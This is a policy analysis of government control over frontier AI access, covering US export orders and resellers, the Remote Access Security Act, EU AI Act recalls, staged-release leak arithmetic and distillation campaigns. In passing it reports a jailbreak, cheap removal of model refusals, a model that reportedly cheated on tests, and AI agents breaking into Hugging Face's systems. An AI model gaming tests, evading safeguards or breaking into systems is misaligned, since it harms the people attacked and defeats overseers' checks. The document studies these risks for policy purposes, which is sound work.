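Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion sued the government in a federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order. Legion argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under export law. It also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", a category that includes books and films and that American sanctions law protects from some government restrictions.

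Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, which the company's own lawyers published. The court therefore did not decide whether a model is controlled technology or whether using one is an export. A developer that received a similar letter would face the same uncertainty and would probably have to shut off access before a judge could hear the case.

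Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to use if they do not cooperate with the government before release. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can voluntarily give officials access to a model up to 30 days early and help choose its first outside users. After what happened to Fable, developers may think declining is risky.

### What could Washington do about resellers?

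The June order was addressed to Anthropic and did not mention resellers. Transfer stations could not sell the real Fable 5 while Anthropic had it switched off, but nothing in the order stopped them from selling it again in July.

Dagher, Xiao and Feldman argued in Lawfare in November that the US government already has the tools to act against resellers, and called their sales to China illegal. Some resellers do break the law, for example by using stolen payment cards. But selling access to someone in China breaks American export law only if the access counts as an export, which the Legion case left undecided. If it doesn't count as one, a reseller that pays its bills may have broken only the developer's terms.

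Chinese companies can also get access openly through foreign subsidiaries. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but that listing did not make the sales illegal. The Atlantic Council notes that the government went back to letting developers choose their customers after it lifted the June order.

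The government could put a reseller on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. A listing would make it harder for the reseller to buy advanced chips, but most resellers need only accounts and an ordinary server. It might not stop the reseller from using Claude, because using a model may not be an export. S&P Global reported in July that BIS had not added anyone to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

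Treasury sanctions could reach further, because they can forbid Americans from providing services to a named person or company, even if those services are not exports. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. When Okta reported Poison Claude, Cloudflare was free to keep carrying traffic for the service's second domain. If the Treasury had sanctioned the operators, Cloudflare would have needed a licence or an exemption to continue. Sanctions would do less to stop customers from paying in yuan or cryptocurrency.

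An article in Just Security proposes using the Entity List and sanctions in stages against Chinese companies that distil American models. These measures would probably work better against a large AI company, which has investors and foreign customers to lose, than against a small transfer station. A station may have changed its name and address by the time officials identify its operator and prepare a case. The government might do more damage to the trade by pursuing those who supply many stations with accounts and identity checks.

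Officials would also need a definition of a Chinese customer that covers companies registered elsewhere. The *BLADE Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, defines a "person of concern" to include foreign companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a country of concern, and those that such a company directs or controls. This definition would cover a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, and a shell company with a local owner if investigators could prove who controlled it. An independent Singapore reseller whose only link to China was its customers would be harder to fit into either category.

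### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would remove some of the doubt about export law. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, require licences for it and punish violations. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), officials would first have to find that the use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

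The bill's supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting chips that they cannot legally buy. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill for this reason but argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. The bill might also help the government restrict access to models, but BIS would still have to show that a particular model was a controlled item, so the bill alone would not make it illegal to sell Claude in China.

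The bill had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Unless the Senate passes it and the president signs it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill also strengthens Legion's argument, because Congress would have had less reason to propose giving BIS power over remote access if BIS already had it.

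### The November 2026 rule on chips

On 19 November, without waiting for Congress, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into force a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing controls through data centres in third countries. WilmerHale questions whether current law gives BIS all the authority it claims in the rule.

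A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips abroad if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips at about 15,800 units each. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that data centres already providing this much computing to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

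The rule covers computing power, whereas transfer stations sell a model's answers. But Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule applies when a customer uses the computing power to train or supply models for restricted companies, so a foreign data centre that ran Claude mainly for a large Chinese company might need a licence. A programmer in Shanghai uses only a tiny part of a data centre's capacity, and a small transfer station would probably also fall below the rule's threshold. The rule applies to hardware sent abroad, so it doesn't seem to cover requests that go to a data centre in the United States.

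In the same rule, BIS formally removed the Biden administration's January 2025 control on model weights, which covered certain advanced closed models but not open-weight ones. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the control, and some commentators on the Fable order wrote as if it no longer existed. It was the export control that most clearly applied to a model, and BIS removed it five months after claiming a broader and less certain power over access. To stop an American company from sending a closed model's weights abroad, officials would now probably need another letter like Lutnick's.

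### Recalls under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act expressly allows the European Commission to restrict general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission can demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model through an API or by examining its source code. It can then ask the developer to correct a breach of the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first discuss the problem with the developer and accept binding promises instead.

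A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and does not seem to have recalled a model yet. This procedure is closer than Lutnick's letter to what Anthropic asked for, but it could take longer, leaving a dangerous model in use in the meantime.

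If the Commission ordered a recall of a closed model, the developer could block European accounts and have its cloud partners do the same. It would only have to check whether customers were in the EU, not their nationality, though a VPN could hide their location. Because the model could stay on sale elsewhere, some European customers might seek unauthorised access through the same kind of resellers that programmers in China use.

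Recalling an open-weight model would accomplish much less because people would keep the copies they had already saved, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The AI Act defines the recall of a finished AI system as getting it back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer usually can't do any of these things to a model that people have downloaded.

European authorities could still act against businesses that use the weights. National regulators can order a company to withdraw an AI product that poses a risk, whether it runs on a closed or an open model. This power, like Moonshot's licence terms for K3, would work best for models too large for most customers to run themselves.

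### When does a modifier become responsible?

Someone who changes a model can take on the legal duties of its provider, the AI Act's term for the developer that puts a model on the market. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens when the change uses more than one-third of the computing used to train the original. If training the original took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a company that used more than 10²⁴ to modify it would become the provider of a new model. For most models, the company would have to document its changes and additional training data, but not the original developer's work. If both the original and the modified model were powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, the company would also have to assess and reduce the dangers.

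Cursor's Composer 2 is an example of a modification that could qualify. Cursor says its own training used about three times as much computing as Moonshot had used for the base model, or nine times the threshold. If Cursor sells Composer 2 in the EU, it would probably be the provider of a new model, unless the Commission decided that a coding model was too specialised to count as general-purpose.

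Most modifications use far less computing. A hobbyist who trains a LoRA or removes a model's refusals can do it with a tiny fraction of the original computing, and so would not become a provider under the guidelines. The threshold spares small businesses a lot of paperwork when they adapt a model to their own documents. But computing is a poor measure of danger, because removing a model's safeguards takes much less computing than teaching it to program well. Other laws still apply to what people do with the modified model, such as making illegal images.

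### Whom can each measure reach?

The table compares whom each measure affects and what it leaves unrestricted. In most cases, a government can restrict the customer only through a company it can identify.

| Measure | Developer | Cloud host | Reseller | Customer | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US letter like the one to Anthropic | Yes, if the legal theory holds | Yes, for the developer's hosted model | Only by cutting off its supply | Loses hosted access | No |
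| US sanctions on a named reseller | Must stop serving it | Must stop serving it | Yes, until it reopens under another name | Has to find another seller | No |
| Remote Access Security Act, if it passes | Possibly, if BIS controls the model | Yes, for controlled chips | Possibly, if BIS controls the model | May lose remote access | No |
| US chip rule of November 2026 | Only if it uses affected data centres | Yes, abroad and above the threshold | Rarely | Chinese companies may lose large-scale computing | Only if it runs on affected rented chips |
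| EU recall of a model | Yes | Yes, for the developer's hosted model | Only by cutting off its supply | Loses authorised access in the EU | No |
| EU duties on modifiers | Keeps its duties for the original | Only if it makes a large modification | Only if it makes a large modification | Only if it makes a large modification | No, but the modifier may have duties |

A government can restrict a closed model by first giving an order to the developer, then extending it to cloud hosts if necessary. For an open-weight model, it has to pursue hosts and businesses separately, and may need other countries' help to reach those abroad. Neither approach would recover weights from a private computer, so a government that considers a model too dangerous for the public has to act before the developer publishes the weights.

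## How much delay does a staged release still buy?

A staged release gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses in their systems before attackers have the same model, and it gives the developer time to find faults in the model and its safeguards while few people are using it. Defenders keep this advantage until attackers gain the same ability as the approved users, which can happen long before the planned stage ends.

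The delay from a staged release can end early in three ways. Someone may leak the weights or a login. A rival may copy some of the model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation). Or another developer may independently build an equally capable model. In all three cases, the developer of a closed model can keep correcting the model's faults, so it is mainly the defenders who lose time.

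### How fast do leaks use up the delay?

Nobody has measured how often organisations leak models entrusted to them, so the rates below are assumptions. Suppose a developer gives a model's weights to 50 organisations for a six-month stage, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in any month. That makes 300 monthly chances of a leak, so the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.999^300, or 26%. With 500 organisations, it is 95%.

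The developer can't recall leaked weights, so the first leak ends the protected time. Its average length is:

expected protected time = (1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

Here λ is the total monthly leak rate, T is the length of the stage in months, and e is about 2.718. With 50 organisations, λ is 50 × 0.001 = 0.05, and the developer can expect about 5.2 protected months out of six. With 500, λ is 0.5 and the figure drops to 1.9.

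Extending the stage adds little protection unless there are few recipients. If the developer doubled it to a year, the expected protected time would rise from 5.2 to 9.0 months with 50 organisations, but only from 1.9 to 2.0 with 500.

Some repairs also take a minimum amount of time. Suppose a software company takes one month to fix a flaw and its customers take two more to install the update. The chance of no leak in those three months is 86% with 50 recipients and 22% with 500.

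Participants in Project Glasswing got access to Mythos Preview, not its weights, so Anthropic could end a breach by closing an account, and the important figure is how long a breach lasts. Suppose outsiders get in, on average, two months after the developer closed the last breach, and the developer takes half a month to cut them off. Each cycle lasts 2.5 months, so outsiders have access 20% of the time, or 1.2 months of a six-month stage. Half a month is plausible, since the Discord group had been using Mythos Preview for two weeks when Bloomberg reported the breach. If the developer cut outsiders off in half the time, they would have access 11% of the time.

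The same arithmetic shows why bans do little against transfer stations. Qian writes that suppliers can set up a new proxy within hours of a ban. If an account lasts ten days and replacing it takes six hours, the station's customers have access about 98% of the time. A reseller of a restricted model would have more trouble recovering from a ban because it would need a login from another approved organisation.

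These calculations assume that leaks are independent, but recipients may share a contractor, a cloud platform or a piece of insecure software. If all 50 organisations in the first example relied on one contractor with a 2% monthly chance of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak in six months would rise from 26% to 34%. Cutting the list to ten organisations would reduce it only to 17%, because they would still rely on the same contractor. Leaks may also cluster if a thief uses the same flaw against many recipients at once. For a given average risk, clustering makes a leak-free stage more likely, but it could also force a developer that gave out access to close dozens of accounts in a day.

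The risk is also unlikely to stay constant. Thieves have more reason to attack once a developer announces what its model can do, and they can pick the recipient with the weakest security.

### How much do rivals copy through distillation?

Distillation erodes a developer's lead gradually. Anthropic first made detailed accusations on 23 February 2026, when it said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said MiniMax and Moonshot wanted Claude's skill at programming and using software tools. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, which it could use as training examples, and to grade other answers against set criteria. A developer can use such grades to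 reward its own model for good answers.

The company said it used request metadata to trace requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It said it detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training, and checked the timing against MiniMax's published plans. These details make the accusations more credible, though outsiders can't inspect the records.

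In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to US lawmakers, described in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. It said the campaign would help Chinese companies reach the hacking ability of Mythos Preview sooner.

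The White House had already raised the issue in a memo of 23 April, which said foreign organisations, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The government may have had its own intelligence, but it wrote the memo two months after Anthropic's accusations and could have relied partly on them. It promised to share information with companies, help develop good practice and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. Uren found this underwhelming because the government had committed only to exploring penalties.

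#### How much ability did the answers transfer?

CNAS argues that the quantities are large enough to matter. It cites Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who estimates that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned its reasoning model, R1, on only 6.4 billion tokens of example answers. CNAS concludes that even a third of the tokens in the exchanges would exceed R1's fine-tuning dataset by orders of magnitude.

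A third of the total would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times R1's dataset. But the three companies did not take equal shares. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges, so if its exchanges were of average length, it got roughly 1 billion to 4 billion tokens, which is less than R1's dataset. On these figures, the case for a large effect is much stronger for MiniMax than for DeepSeek.

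The number of tokens is also a poor measure of how much a model learned from them. CNAS explains that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Distillation might explain why Chinese models do relatively well on programming tests and worse on abstract puzzles, but their developers may instead have spent more effort on programming because customers pay for it.

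CNAS therefore relies on indirect evidence. A researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai has urged Chinese companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts", and Epoch AI found that distillation improved some public models on particular tests. CNAS also argues that it would be strange for large, competitive companies to run the campaigns if they weren't worth the money. But resold access is cheap, so a company could profit from a modest improvement, and the campaigns are not evidence that it would have fallen far behind without them.

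People also disagree about what is wrong with the practice. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models, but it objects to false accounts, breach of its terms and competitors' use of the results.

#### Are resellers' logs another source?

Developers may also be counting the wrong traffic. Qian argues that most customers of the proxy networks use them for purposes other than distillation, and that Anthropic and the White House misread the networks as distillation tools built by a few laboratories. If resellers sell those customers' conversations, as Anthropic alleges happened with SenseTime, a Chinese company could get useful training data without running a distillation campaign. The conversations would come from ordinary work, so they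 would lack the repetitive prompts that Anthropic looks for.

Uren goes further and assumes that the logs are a by-product already used for distillation. He relies on Qian's article, which says nobody has verified systematic sales. The logs are therefore a plausible source of data for distillation, but the size of that source is unknown.

The count of detected campaigns may also be incomplete, because developers cannot see everything that happens on partners' servers. CNAS notes that Amazon promises its cloud customers not to share their prompts and answers with the companies that made the models. A distiller that split its requests between Anthropic and Amazon could therefore hide part of the campaign from both. Counts of exchanges could also be too high, because networks that mix distillation with unrelated customers' requests make it harder to know which exchanges to include.

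#### Does staging delay distillation?

Copying a model this way takes many of its answers, which gives the developer some protection while the model is restricted. An approved security firm that suddenly sent millions of requests would stand out. General release quickly removes this protection. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

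When Alibaba's alleged campaign ended, Mythos Preview was open only to approved organisations, and Anthropic did not release Fable 5 to the public until four days later. The operators were probably copying weaker Claude models. Programming skills copied from those models could still help a rival build a model that is good at hacking, but the campaign is not evidence that anyone copied Mythos.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

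A developer can prevent every leak and still lose its lead when someone publishes an equally capable model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 analysis put the lag at about three months.

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. It repeated each comparison many times with resampled test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the repeats. This standard is generous, because a model that is probably still behind can meet it. When Epoch AI instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The true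 gap may be larger still, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. Epoch AI also leaves out closed models without enough public results, and these can include models that developers are holding back.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined the hacking ability of open models in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that they trail the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, matched closed models released four months earlier. It was nearly seven months behind on longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step corporate network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives less weight to the second result because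 it had fewer such simulations. The simulations also had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

In the worked example, a four-month lag limits the protected time to four months, even if nobody leaks anything. The table uses T = 4 instead of T = 6, on the assumption that the lag starts on the first day of the stage.

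| Arrangement | Protected months in a six-month stage | With a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| No leaks | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Weights given to 50 organisations | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Weights given to 500 organisations | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Access only, with outsiders inside 20% of the time | 4.8 | 3.2 |

The lag matters most to developers that prevent leaks well. With 500 holders of the weights, a leak will probably come before the open models catch up, so the cap set by the lag shortens the defenders' time by only about a week. If the lag is six or seven months, as in some of the estimates, it does not shorten a six-month stage at all.

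#### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview provides an early test of these averages. Zhipu (Z.ai) released the open-weight GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that, on a test that uses flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If this test were typical, nearly all of Anthropic's lead would have disappeared in four months.

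Other tests point to a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October, GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached on hacking tasks six to seven months earlier. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A similar progression in closed models began with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released eight months before GLM-5.3.

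Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. Closed models do this too. Chrome's JavaScript engine is open source, so memory could have affected that test as well, though Irregular's review did not cover it. Anthropic also competes with Zhipu and has an interest in warning about open-weight models. GLM-5.3 has probably caught up with Mythos Preview on some tasks, but the evidence does not show that it has caught up overall.

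A rival with a closed model can catch up sooner. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available through its API on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement. AISI says these two models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. OpenAI could still filter requests to GPT-5.5 and close accounts, so defenders lost less than if it had published the weights.

### Is a few months' delay worth having?

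Even a head start of two or three months can be valuable if defenders make the most urgent repairs first. Project Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in eight weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in publicly disclosed software vulnerabilities after Mythos, which it treated as a sign that AI was finding flaws at scale. The timing suggests that defenders were using their head start, although disclosing a flaw doesn't mean anyone has installed the repair.

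A breach of access does not necessarily cancel this benefit. The developer's filters still apply to a stolen or resold login, and the developer can cap the account's usage. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for a single attempt at its 32-step attack. An intruder who ran many such attempts through a contractor's login would risk being noticed, whereas someone with the weights could run them in private.

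But some attacks need very little computing. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. It combined them into a working attack in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of a person's attention. A limit on volume probably wouldn't expose an intruder who needed so few requests. An intruder with two weeks of access to Mythos could leave with several attacks that kept working after the developer closed the account. Approved accounts also tend to have weaker filters. A handful of skilled criminals could therefore do serious harm during a breach that looks minor in the model above.

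#### Repairs can help attackers too

When a software company publishes a repair, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not updated. This used to require expertise that few people had. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox repairs, and had turned repairs to the core of Windows into eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the slowest of the Windows attacks took about 5.7 hours. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's conclusion that one person could turn a month's worth of repairs into attacks in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars.

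By October, attackers did not need Mythos to turn software fixes into attacks. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox fixes for roughly $1,000 each, after the code became public but before users received the update. It succeeded for six Firefox releases.

The flaws that Glasswing's partners find can therefore become more dangerous for people who install updates late. Axios notes that most attacks already use known flaws that organisations have not fixed. A company may need time to test an update for crashes and then shut down a system to install it. Browsers normally update themselves, so a staged release can give a browser maker enough time to get a fix to most users. But a factory or hospital that can stop its machines only a few times a year may still be exposed when the protected time ends.

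#### Defenders outside the programme

A narrow release also withholds the model from many of the people it is meant to protect. A regional hospital may get fixes from a software company that has Mythos, but it can't use Mythos to examine its own network or the old programs that only it still uses. Open-weight models can help defenders who are left out. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

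Both views are probably right, but for different defenders. Hugging Face employs people who can put an unfamiliar model to use during an attack. A hospital without such staff gains little from access to the model and relies mostly on repairs made by others, so giving its suppliers early access may help it more.

A small group of early users is also less likely to find the model's own faults. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 sessions. Approved users who run 20,000 sessions have an 18% chance of seeing it, while a million public sessions would almost certainly reveal it. If the developer has relaxed the safeguards for approved users, they may not test the public version's safeguards at all. The jailbreak that led to the June export order became known within three days of Fable 5's public release, despite two months of restricted use of Mythos Preview.

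The developer could admit more defenders, but every new organisation is another possible source of a breach. Suppose the programme in the access example, with a breach every two months, had 50 organisations. If the developer admitted 200 with similar security, outsiders would get in four times as often, about half a month after the last breach was closed. If each breach still took 15 days to find and close, outsiders would have access 50% of the time instead of 20%. To get back to 20%, the developer would have to find and close each breach in about four days.
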